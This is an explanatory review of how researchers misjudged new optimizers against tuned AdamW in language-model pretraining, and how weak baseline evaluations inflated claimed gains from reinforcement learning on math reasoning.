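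AdamW treats every parameter separately, but most of a Transformer's parameters belong to matrices, and Muon and SOAP make use of this. Muon accumulates the gradients of a weight matrix W in a momentum matrix M. Any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains the strength of M along each of them. Muon discards the strengths:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,UV^{\top} - \eta\lambda W$$

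If M has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon moves equally far in both. Finding U and V exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon scales M down to a matrix X and applies this formula five times:

$$X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,(XX^{\top})X + 2.0315\,(XX^{\top})^2X$$

Each step replaces a strength s with 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Over five steps, a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and then 0.71, so the result is only roughly 1. The embeddings and the output layer still use AdamW.

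SOAP performs AdamW's calculation in rotated coordinates. For a gradient matrix G, it keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG and periodically updates their eigenvectors. It rotates the gradient to line up with these eigenvectors, divides by √v, and rotates the result back. Wen and colleagues call Muon, SOAP and similar designs matrix-based, and AdamW and its close relatives scalar-based.

### Where the large speedups came from

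A speedup of 2 means an optimizer needs half as many tokens as AdamW to reach the same loss. That would be a large saving, since pretraining accounted for over 95 percent of the cost of training the language model DeepSeek V3. Wen and colleagues checked how the earlier papers had made their comparisons.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Original comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | Incomplete shuffling of the data kept AdamW's learning rate low |
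| MARS | 2 | AdamW baseline similar to Sophia's |
| Muon (Kimi team) | 2 | Low AdamW learning rate; some runs compared before the end of training |
| SOAP | 1.4 | AdamW tuned separately |
| SPlus | 2 | Constant learning rate |
| DION | 3 | Less training text than usual for the model's size |

Many papers had copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters by changing only the learning rate. In their sweeps, the best learning rate for a model with 130 million parameters was 0.008, about 13 times the GPT-3 value. A new optimizer that was twice as fast as AdamW with the GPT-3 settings may therefore have been no faster than a tuned AdamW.

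Sophia's designers tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made high learning rates unstable. Their AdamW baseline was therefore poorly tuned for training on properly shuffled text. With full shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below half a billion parameters.

The first version of the MARS paper reported that AdamW did much better with a learning rate of 0.003, a reason to doubt the paper's own baseline. The SOAP paper tuned AdamW independently, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times came closest to what Wen and colleagues measured, which was 1.2 to 1.3 times for SOAP on mid-sized models.

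Published speedups for Muon over AdamW varied widely even before this study. Muon was 1.3 times as fast in a public contest to train a small GPT quickly, and twice as fast in the Kimi team's experiments. Shah and a team at Essential AI tested it on models of up to 4 billion parameters in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), and their results amount to a speedup of only 1.1 to 1.2 times, according to Wen and colleagues.

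Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig had reached similar conclusions in a 2021 comparison of optimizers, though it did not cover language model pretraining. Wen and colleagues summarise the study as finding that the best optimizer depended on the problem and that unequal tuning could explain most of the claimed speedups.

AlgoPerf, a benchmark and competition for training algorithms, was a response to this kind of problem. It fixes the hardware and the tuning rules, and measures how long each algorithm takes to reach a target score on image, text, speech and graph tasks. Wen and colleagues report that matrix-based optimizers and Nesterov momentum, a small change to how AdamW uses its running average, both beat AdamW in the competition, which agrees with their own ranking.

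Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, used eight tasks from the AlgoPerf benchmark to test new optimizers that set their own learning rate. These did poorly with default values from the literature. Kasimbeg and colleagues then searched for settings that worked across all the tasks at once. The best of the new optimizers improved greatly but remained slightly behind AdamW with Nesterov momentum, tuned the same way.

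### Tuning eleven optimizers in three phases

Wen and colleagues used models of the Llama 2 type with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They also varied the amount of training text. A common rule, named after the language model Chinchilla, recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, and they trained on one, two, four and eight times that amount. For the largest model, eight times the Chinchilla amount is 193 billion tokens. Sweeping every hyperparameter at every size would have cost too much, so they worked in three phases:

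1. For each optimizer, they varied one hyperparameter at a time and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing helped. They did so for the three smaller models at the Chinchilla amount, and for the smallest model at two, four and eight times that amount.
2. They identified the hyperparameters whose best values changed with the size of the model or the amount of text. They retuned only those for the 300- and 520-million-parameter models on more text.
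3. They fitted a formula to the 12 best values of each of these hyperparameters and used it to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model.

With N parameters and D tokens, the formula for a hyperparameter h is

$$h(N,D) = \alpha N^{-A}D^{-B} + \beta$$

They checked the predicted AdamW settings against a full sweep at 1.2 billion parameters and the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. The loss was within 0.003 of the best in the sweep. They did this full check only for AdamW, which matters for the later dispute.

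The sweeps found that the best settings differed widely between optimizers. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron (another matrix-based optimizer) and 0.6 for Lion (a scalar-based optimizer that needs less memory). Earlier papers had often used the same value for every optimizer, which puts any optimizer that needs a different value at a disadvantage.

To calculate speedups, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's losses for each model size. They used the curve to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss, and divided that by the number of tokens the other optimizer used.

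### A lead that shrank with model size

These are the final losses in nats per token. Lower is better, and "1×" and "8×" are multiples of the Chinchilla amount of text.

| Parameters | AdamW, 1× | Muon, 1× | AdamW, 8× | Muon, 8× | SOAP, 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 3.529 | 3.464 | 3.262 | 3.240 | 3.240 |
| 300 million | 3.264 | 3.224 | 3.043 | 3.032 | 3.030 |
| 520 million | 3.110 | 3.073 | 2.913 | 2.900 | 2.899 |
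| 1.2 billion | 2.905 | 2.886 | 2.752 | 2.748 | 2.749 |

Muon beat AdamW in every comparison, and SOAP beat it at 8×. For models of up to 520 million parameters, the matrix-based optimizers were typically about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW and never more than 1.4 times. The scalar-based ones averaged less than 1.2 times AdamW's speed. Muon's lead in loss fell from 0.065 for the smallest model at 1× to 0.004 for the largest at 8×.

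At 1.2 billion parameters, a small change to AdamW gave nearly all the benefit of the new optimizers. AdamW with Nesterov momentum reached a loss of 2.749 at 8×, the same as SOAP and 0.001 higher than Muon. Muon's slightly lower loss did not lead to higher accuracy on ten tasks, where it averaged 66.98 percent, compared with 67.15 percent for ordinary AdamW.

The 1.1 figure is less certain than it looks. A curve through AdamW's four losses at this size gives Muon a speedup of 1.10 at 8×. If different settings raised or lowered Muon's loss by 0.003, the smallest improvement that counted in the first phase, that would reduce the speedup to 1.02 or increase it to 1.19. The claimed 2-times speedups are well outside this range, but speedups of 1.1 and 1.2 are hard to tell apart.

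Wen and colleagues also fitted formulas to predict the loss of larger models, and concluded that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 1×. The predicted losses are 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW. The typical errors of the fits are 0.005 and 0.003, both larger than the difference between the predictions, so the extrapolation doesn't show which optimizer would be better.

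Some of the rankings among the new optimizers are just as close. Wen and colleagues say that SOAP overtakes Muon on 16 times the Chinchilla amount of text, but its lead was 0.001 for both models they tested. They also say that AdamW with Nesterov momentum beat Muon on the smallest model at 16×. Its score of 3.200 was slightly better than Muon's 3.202 with a learning rate of 0.008, but their tables also list a Muon run with a learning rate of 0.004 that scored 3.192, which is better than both.

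SOAP was equally sensitive. On the 520-million-parameter model at 8×, it scored 2.899 with its best learning rate and 2.906 with twice that rate. MARS also scored 2.906, so doubling the learning rate erased SOAP's lead. Poor tuning can therefore hide a new method's advantage as easily as it can make the method look twice as fast.

### Why loss curves cross

Comparisons made partway through training can also give the wrong ranking. The learning rate usually rises at the start of training and falls close to zero by the end. While it is high, random differences between batches keep pushing the parameters away from good values, which adds to the loss. For plain gradient descent near the minimum of a simple loss hw²/2, if the noise in the gradient has variance σ², the extra loss is approximately

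$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}$$

The loss from this noise is proportional to the learning rate η, so most of it disappears as the learning rate falls. Suppose one optimizer has a loss of 3.30 late in training, including 0.20 from noise, and another has a loss of 3.25, including 0.10 from noise. The second seems better, but if the learning rate then fell to zero with no other progress, the first would finish at 3.10 and the second at 3.15, and their curves would cross.

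Wen and colleagues found loss curves that crossed more than once. In other runs, an unsuitable weight decay gave a fast start followed by a plateau. They therefore recommend comparing optimizers only at the end of training, after the learning rate has fallen for both. Comparing optimizers at 10,000 steps requires a separate 10,000-step run for each, because the learning rate is still high in the middle of a longer run.

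### A second benchmark with a different ranking

In the same month, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) published another large comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, which also varied model size, batch size and training length. According to Wen and colleagues, both groups found that weight decay is essential, that the learning rate should fall to a small value, and that MARS beats ordinary AdamW. But Semenov and colleagues ranked MARS and AdEMAMix, another relative of AdamW, above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found Muon clearly faster than MARS.

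Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. The variance of gradient noise is inversely proportional to batch size, so it is 20 times as large with 20,000 tokens as with 400,000. MARS and AdEMAMix reduce noise by combining gradients from different steps, which helps most when batches are small. Hardware probably influenced both groups' choices. Wen and colleagues had 128 Google TPU chips, which need large batches to work efficiently, and Semenov and colleagues seem to have used between one and eight graphics cards.

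Batch size can't explain the whole disagreement, because Semenov and colleagues also trained 720-million-parameter models on batches of a million tokens. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference in those runs to tuning. They say Semenov and colleagues took learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 from smaller experiments, while their own sweeps at 520 million parameters favoured 0.004 to 0.008. Wen and colleagues also gave Muon separate learning rates for the matrices and the embeddings, which improved its results.

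This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one side of the dispute, and Wen and colleagues call it the result of an initial investigation. Later evidence suggests that small batches alone are not enough to make Muon perform poorly. The group that found a steady speedup of 1.4 times used batches of about 130,000 tokens, close to the larger of the batch sizes at which Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly. But the group compared Muon with AdamW, not with MARS or AdEMAMix, so it did not test the disputed ranking directly.

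Early versions of Muon also had mismatched step sizes. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (Zhao, 2026) attributes the original version's poor results to this mismatch. When Muon updates a matrix with m rows and n columns, a typical entry changes by η/√max(m, n). For a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix, that is η/64, while the embeddings, which AdamW updates, change by up to about η. The Kimi team multiplied Muon's step by 0.2√max(m, n), so a typical entry changes by 0.2η whatever the matrix's size, similar to AdamW. According to Zhao, the corrected version did well in both benchmarks.

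### Adjusting the settings to the width of the model

In December 2025, the group that found the steady speedup argued that the gains had shrunk because of poor tuning. Its models had the same widths and depths as those of Wen and colleagues, and 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters by its own count. It tuned every optimizer thoroughly on the smallest model, then used one rule to calculate the learning rate for the larger models and another to calculate the weight decay.

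The first rule comes from the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which is designed to keep the effect of each training step on a layer's output the same as the layer gets wider. AdamW changes each entry of a matrix by about η, the learning rate. A layer with n inputs adds up n of these changes, so if they all act in the same direction, the output changes by about n times η. Doubling the width therefore requires halving the learning rate. Muon's update has a strength of about 1 in every direction regardless of the matrix's size, so its learning rate for these matrices can stay the same.

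The second rule concerns ηλ, the share by which weight decay shrinks the parameters at each step. The group found that this share should be inversely proportional to the width for AdamW, Muon and Shampoo, the matrix-based optimizer from which SOAP was developed. With AdamW, λ can stay fixed because η already falls as the model gets wider, but with Muon η doesn't fall, so a fixed λ is too strong for a wide model.

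For example, the smallest model in both studies is 512 units wide and the largest is 1,536, three times as wide. From the smallest to the largest, AdamW's learning rate falls to a third, and so does ηλ. If the weight decay isn't lowered, Muon's ηλ stays the same, so it is three times too high for the largest model.

With both rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size. AdamW had its own correctly scaled settings, so the gain didn't come from a weak baseline. When the group kept the small model's settings for all sizes, the speedup fell rapidly. When it gave Muon the scaling that suits AdamW, with both the learning rate and ηλ inversely proportional to the width, the speedup at 1.4 billion parameters was below 1.1. Doubling or halving the learning rate and weight decay of the larger models didn't improve the loss of any optimizer.

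Wen and colleagues could easily have missed this problem with their procedure. As the scale changed, they retuned four hyperparameters for AdamW, including weight decay, but only the learning rate for Muon. They did not retune a hyperparameter if a single value came within 0.0064 of the best loss in all six settings of the first phase. That tolerance is larger than Muon's lead of 0.004 on the largest model at 8×. Muon's best learning rate was 0.004 and its weight decay was 0.1 both on that model at 8× and on the smallest model at 16×, so their product ηλ was the same for models that differed threefold in width.

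Comparing 1.4 with 1.1 also overstates the disagreement between the two results. The December group measured its steady speedup on models trained with the Chinchilla amount of text. For that amount, Wen and colleagues' losses at 1.2 billion parameters imply a speedup of almost 1.2 for Muon, so the speedups at comparable settings are about 1.2 and 1.4. The December result doesn't show whether the rules also preserve the gain on eight times as much text. Testing that would require rerunning Muon at 1.2 billion parameters on the larger amount of text with a lower weight decay.

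Wen and colleagues presented their paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026 and revised it that October. The revision still gives the figure of 1.1 and does not mention the December result. But three of its four authors had already accepted part of the explanation in June, when Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* that the gains shrink when the optimizers use the standard, constant weight decay.

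They proposed replacing weight decay with Hyperball, a method that fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update. Otherwise, a matrix can grow during training, and the same update then changes it by a smaller proportion. Their post about the method says they had been looking for a way to keep Muon's speedup at larger amounts of compute. On models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as baselines with weight decay, measured in tokens.

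Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026), at Microsoft, proved that weight decay has almost no effect once the size of a matrix is fixed. The reason is simple algebra. An ordinary step gives (1 − ηλ)W − ηu, where u is the update. Rescaling this to a fixed size gives the same matrix as rescaling

$$W - \frac{\eta}{1-\eta\lambda}\,u$$

so weight decay only raises the learning rate slightly. With ηλ = 0.0004, the increase is 0.04 percent. This removes one of the two settings that had to change with width. It also means that the most informative baseline for Hyperball is Muon with correctly scaled weight decay, since constant weight decay is a weak baseline for wide models.

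### Muon as the new baseline

Muon is now used well beyond small experiments. The documentation of Forgather, a machine learning software project, lists Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and INTELLECT-3 as large language models trained with it. Kimi K2 used a variant called MuonClip. PyTorch, the most widely used training library, now includes Muon. This adoption shows that Muon works at that scale and that experienced teams think it is worth using. It doesn't show how much faster Muon is than AdamW, because that would require training a second model of the same size with a well-tuned AdamW.

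Researchers have also begun to measure new optimizers against Muon. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) adds a form of AdamW's scaling to Muon and reports reaching Muon's final loss up to 1.33 times as fast on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The paper describes its Muon baseline as well tuned, and says tests at 3 or 7 billion parameters would need carefully matched tuning for every baseline.

The speedups above count tokens or the model's computation and leave out the optimizer's computation. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of Muon and AdamW depended on whether they were compared at equal data or equal training time. Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 settings for each optimizer on very small models, then trained the best settings with five random seeds. With the same amount of text, Muon had the lower test loss with every seed, by an average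 of 4.8 percent on a language model with 18 million parameters and 7.0 percent on one with 34 million. With the same training time, AdamW was better by 3.6 percent on the smaller model and 0.7 percent on the larger one, though the 0.7 percent difference could be chance.

Muon was slow in these tests because the models and batches were so small. For a matrix whose shorter side is m, the five rounds of Muon's formula take at most 30m²n operations, where n is the longer side. Running the model forwards and backwards takes about 6mn operations for each token. With B tokens in a batch, Muon's extra work as a share of the total is therefore at most about

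$$\frac{30m^2n}{6mnB} = \frac{5m}{B}$$

The formula gives 31 percent for Akhtar and colleagues' smaller language model, which has matrices 256 units wide and batches of 4,096 tokens, and 0.7 percent for Wen and colleagues' largest model, which has a width of 1,536 and batches of about a million tokens. In the small tests, the optimizer took more than half of the training time, much more than the formula suggests. Akhtar and colleagues could not determine how much of this came from inefficient use of the graphics card, and they warn against applying their timings to larger models. They cite larger studies, including a 2026 study by Khona and others, that found Muon reached a lower loss for the same computation.

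The results also show the effect of tuning too little. With only one of the 23 settings, chosen at random, Muon's average loss over the run would have been 13.7 percent worse than with its best setting, and AdamW's 7.5 percent worse. With five settings, the figures are 1.7 and 0.4 percent. Testing only a few settings would therefore have hurt Muon more. This depends partly on which settings were on the list, since including more bad ones for Muon would make it look more sensitive.

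Even a reliable advantage in pretraining may not last through later training. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that beyond a certain amount of pretraining text, models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon. For larger models, this reversal happened at a lower ratio of text to parameters. Li and colleagues link it to the margin between a model's score for the correct next token and its scores for wrong ones, relative to the spread among the wrong ones. A larger margin should make the model's predictions harder for fine-tuning to disturb. Muon had the larger margin after pretraining on little text, and AdamW had it after pretraining on a lot.

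## Reinforcement learning for reasoning when the starting model is measured properly

The optimizer disputes were about badly trained baselines. In research on reinforcement learning (RL) for mathematical reasoning, the baseline is usually the same language model before RL, and several 2025 papers tested it badly. They lowered its score by using an unsuitable prompt or a tight limit on answer length, then credited RL with recovering the lost points.

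*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested many of these models under one protocol. RL added little to most models built on one popular starting point, but it clearly improved several others. The results cover small open models and particular training recipes, so they don't show that RL fails in general.

### How RL trains a model on mathematics

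In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. A matching answer gets a reward of 1, and any other answer gets 0. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares solutions to the same problem. If the rewards are R₁ to R_G, solution i has the advantage

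$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose two of eight solutions are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct solutions and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

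GRPO also limits how far one update can go. With r for a token's new probability divided by its old one, it maximises the average of

$$\min\left(rA,\; \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

where the clip function keeps r within the stated range. If ε is 0.2, a token in a good solution stops gaining once it has become 20 percent more likely. This detail matters later, because it may explain why even random rewards can raise scores.

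Researchers usually report pass@1, the share of problems that the model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n attempts at a problem were correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, complain that papers often give the RL model many attempts and the starting model far fewer. A model that gets 2 of 16 attempts right, for example, scores 12.5 percent on pass@1 but 77 percent on pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts drawn from those 16 is correct.

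### How test settings change the score of an unchanged model

Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the test settings for nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, without training them further. They used three sets of competition problems: AIME 2024 (30 questions), AMC 2023 (40) and MATH-500 (500).

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. If the model gives token w the score z, its probability at temperature T is

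$$P(w) = \frac{\exp(z_w/T)}{\sum_v \exp(z_v/T)}$$

When a model chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by 1, it picks the higher-scoring one 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 percent of the time at 0.5, and always at 0. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 changed some models' accuracy by up to 15 points. Varying top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens from the draw, changed accuracy by up to 8 points.

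The limit on output length matters because a model that runs out of tokens gives no final answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write long solutions, are extremely sensitive to this limit. The papers they surveyed used limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

The right prompt depends on the model. Models trained to follow instructions are designed to be used with a chat template, a fixed set of markers around the user's question, and did worse without one. A template can lower the scores of base models, which have only learned to continue text. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the official template substantially lowered the MATH-500 scores of two base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. If researchers train and test such a model with the template, part of the improvement may come from the model adapting to the template.

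A scoring program also has to find the answer in the model's text, and it may check only one place. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example in which a Qwen model and its RL-trained successor both choose the correct option, B. The first writes "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the second puts B in a LaTeX answer box. A program that reads only boxes marks the first answer wrong. On 500 questions from the same science test, this program measured a gain of 30.6 points from RL, while a program that accepted either form measured a gain of 9.8.

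Lyu repeated this for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82 percent of the original gain came from a change of format. When other language models read the answers instead of Lyu's program, the figure was 77 percent. The format effect was close to zero on ordinary mathematics problems, where both models in a pair nearly always used the box. It was also close to zero for a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with another recipe. The results therefore cast more doubt on claims that RL on mathematics improves other skills than they do on the mathematics scores themselves.

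Even the choice of computing cluster affected scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five clusters, and AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another.

### What one question is worth

Each question on the 30-question AIME is worth 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 on AMC and 0.2 on MATH-500. A model that answers 9 AIME questions correctly in one run and 11 in the next rises from 30.0 to 36.7 percent, a difference that many papers would report as progress.

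Such swings are common because the model draws its tokens at random. The trained model stays the same, so this is separate from the effect of the training seed. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each of the nine models with 20 seeds and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15 is probably the full range between runs, because a score based on 30 independent answers, each right or wrong, can have a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The largest standard deviation in their main results for AIME 2024 is 8.9.

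A more typical standard deviation for single-run scores is 5 points. The difference between single runs of two equally good models then has a standard deviation of 7.1 points, so a "gain" of two questions is very weak evidence that one model is better. With ten runs of each model, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to 2.2 points. However, extra runs only make the estimate of a model's score on these 30 questions more precise, and don't show how it would do on 30 others.

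### Gains that remained under one protocol

For their main comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran every model with the same software and type of graphics card, using ten seeds on the small tests and three on the larger ones. They chose the best temperature and a suitable prompt for each model, so they tuned the starting models as carefully as the trained ones. The output limit was 32,768 tokens, or 4,096 for models that could not handle more. These are some of the average scores, in percent.

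| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-1.5B (start)** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B (start)** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 | 76.9 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B (start)** | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |

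R1-Distill-1.5B is a small Qwen model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Open-RS3, which was made by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-1.5B, had a published AIME 2024 score of 46.7. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7, only a point above the starting model, and Tu and colleagues got 30.9 in a separate test. Of the models trained from R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning, only DeepScaleR made gains across the tests that Hochlehnert and colleagues consider robust.

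They may be too strict in counting STILL-3 as showing no significant improvement. Its 6.0-point lead on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference over ten runs, so it is probably real for those 30 questions. Their summary chart compares such gains with the spread of single runs, which is much wider than the uncertainty of a ten-run average. But STILL-3 led by only 1.7 points on AIME 2025, which is well within the noise.

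RL made a clear difference to the base models. SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero gained 13 and 15 points on MATH-500, where single-question luck hardly matters. Open Reasoner Zero gained 19 and also beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned version on five of the six tests. (Hochlehnert and colleagues credit it with winning on all six, but it scored 31.6 on the Minerva test, compared with 34.9.)

They also conclude that RL models overfit to older tests, because gains on AIME 2024 often failed to carry over to AIME 2025. Oat-Zero, for example, gained 7.3 points on the 2024 test and 0.1 on the 2025 test. Overfitting could explain this, but the 2025 questions were also much harder for the untrained model, which solved fewer than three of the 30. RL may have taught the model skills that help with moderately difficult problems but aren't enough for these.

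Models trained on written solutions did better than most RL models in this comparison, but they had the advantage that much larger models had generated those solutions. R1-Distill, the starting model that RL failed to improve, was trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with RL. Part of R1-Distill's strength therefore came from RL on a larger model.

Tu and colleagues closely reproduced some published RL scores. On AIME 2024, they measured 77.3 for AceReason-Nemotron-14B, compared with the published 78.6, and 51.6 for DAPO-Qwen-32B, compared with the published 50.0. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) compares its models with their starting models over 64 runs and reports a significantly higher median and higher quartiles, so the gain did not depend on a lucky seed. Tu and colleagues, who sharply criticize the field's measurements, still describe RL as effective for tasks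 with checkable answers.

### Seven papers with low starting scores

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compares the starting-model scores in seven widely shared RL papers with Qwen's official figures or with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers' scores were much lower than these reference figures, and in several cases the properly measured starting model was better than the paper's trained one. Prabhu also worked on the Hochlehnert study, so the two critiques are not fully independent.

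*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with deliberately useless rewards and, for comparison, with rewards for correct answers. The model's MATH-500 score started at 49.4 and rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 28.8 with rewards for correct answers. The table adds each reported gain to that starting score and compares the result with the 64.3 that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the model before this training.

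| What earned a reward | Reported gain | Score after RL | Lead over 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 28.8 | 78.2 | 13.9 |
| Model's own majority answer | 26.5 | 75.9 | 11.6 |
| Particular wrong answer | 24.6 | 74.0 | 9.7 |
| Correct answer to one problem, used throughout | 24.4 | 73.8 | 9.5 |
| Nothing (random) | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Correct format | 16.4 | 65.8 | 1.5 |

When the starting model is measured properly, all the trained models still beat it, but the gain from random rewards falls from 74 percent to 47 percent of the gain from correct rewards. Rewarding the format alone added almost nothing beyond what better test settings would have achieved.

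This calculation combines scores from two set-ups, which is a weakness of the whole critique. Chandak and colleagues did not retest the trained models, whose scores might also have risen with better settings. The higher starting score is well supported, because the papers on SimpleRL-Zoo and another method, Absolute Zero, also report about 64. The corrected gain of 13.9 from correct rewards is also close to the 12.6 and 15.1 that Hochlehnert and colleagues found for SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero, who used the same starting model and one set-up throughout. The reported gains were therefore poorly supported and probably much too large.

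In another of the seven papers, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained R1-Distill-1.5B on very few problems. RL seems to have raised the model's score less than testing the starting model properly would have.

| Test | Start, Wang and colleagues | After RL on 1 problem | After RL on 16 problems | Start, Hochlehnert and colleagues |
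|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.0 | 78.0 | 82.4 | 84.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 60.9 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 71.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.2 | 39.3 | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 24.6 | 22.3 |

After training on one problem, the model scored lower on three of these tests than the untrained model in the other study, and only 0.1 points higher on AMC. A shorter output limit plausibly explains the low starting scores, since this model writes long solutions. But training on the full set of 1,209 problems raised its AMC score to 80.6, well above either starting score.

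In the paper's best-known result, a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, went from 36.0 to 73.6 on MATH-500 after training on a single problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured its starting score as 51.7, which would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9. Wang and colleagues also used test scores to choose which stage of training to report, an advantage the starting model couldn't have.

### How the criticised researchers explain their gains

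Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the format accounts for a large part of the improvement, whether the model is trained on one problem or the full training set. In one of their examples, the untrained model repeats the word "Highlight" and never gives a final answer. They maintain that training on some problems, including their best one, also produces gains that the format fix doesn't explain.

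In one of their own experiments, they replaced the answer to the single training problem, 12.8, with 929725, which the model never produced, so it never earned a reward. The only part of the training objective that could still help was a term that encourages varied output. The model nevertheless reached 64.4, compared with 74.8 when trained with the correct answer. About 28 of the 39 points gained therefore required no reward for correct answers, while the remaining 10 depended on it.

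The *Spurious Rewards* team later reported, in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt without any training, nearly as large a gain as random rewards had produced. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised the abstract of *Spurious Rewards* to warn that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect a genuine improvement in ability. The original version had already reported that useless rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo.

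### Contamination and the effect of random rewards

Random rewards help Qwen more than other models, and low starting scores don't explain why. One possible explanation is contamination, meaning the test problems were in the model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word, and its continuations included the correct answer 53.6 percent of the time. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a newer test, released in May 2025, neither model completed any problem word for word.

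Contamination should raise the starting score too, so it can't explain a gain without a further mechanism. Both Shao and colleagues and Wu, Zhang and colleagues point to clipping. With random rewards, the updates that raise a token's probability and those that lower it cancel out on average. But once the probability has fallen below the lower clipping limit, clipping blocks updates that would lower it further and keeps those that would raise it. Above the upper limit it does the opposite. For a token that starts with a probability of 0.85, with ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so the token never reaches the upper limit and only the upward bias remains. For a token that starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Both can be reached, so neither direction has this advantage.

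Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. According to Shao and colleagues, the model tends to reason in computer code, while Wu, Zhang and colleagues think it mostly repeats memorised answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested their explanation on randomly generated arithmetic problems that could not have appeared online. Only correct rewards led to steady improvement on these problems, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

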